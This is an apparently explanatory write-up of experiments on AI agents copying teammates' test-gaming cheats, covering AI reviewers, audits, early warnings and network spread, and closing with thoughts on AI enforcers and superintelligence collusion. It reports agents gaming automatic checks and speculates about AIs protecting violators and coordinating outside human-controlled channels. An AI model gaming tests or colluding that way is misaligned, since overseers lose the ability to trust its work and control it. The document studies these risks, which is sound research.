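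In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer built on the same model approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. In another, agents read a note in the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. The note reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

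The note didn't include a warning that the next cheat would also be penalized, so the experiment was not a clean test of deterrence. Agents could also see in the record a method that passed a test honest programs failed. Vaid thinks this may be one reason they copied even rejected cheats, and suggests testing whether removing those cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when the record showed it had been accepted. A group of AI enforcers should therefore hear objections before it approves an action, because later objections may have much less effect.

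Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, however, agents received a second problem later in the same conversation. Of those whose first problem had come with an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

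The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that a mixed group of enforcers might resist a habit that would spread through copies of one model. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not be safe in others.

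These experiments are strong evidence that some current agents follow a bad example even when their instructions forbid it, but weak evidence about collusion between superintelligences. The agents were not guarding one another, had no gains to share, and could break the rule with a few lines of code. A superintelligence might pay much less attention to what its teammates do. It might also protect a violator for a reason the experiments did not test, such as a promised share of the world's resources.

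The AI reviewer's record is more encouraging, because it rejected nearly every cheat by agents built on the same model. But it had a clear rule and a short program to read, and it gained nothing by approving a cheat. Humans could preserve some of these conditions by having AI enforcers of different designs judge each case separately, before seeing one another's verdicts. This would limit the spread of bad examples, but it wouldn't stop superintelligences from coordinating if they can find one another outside the channels humans control.
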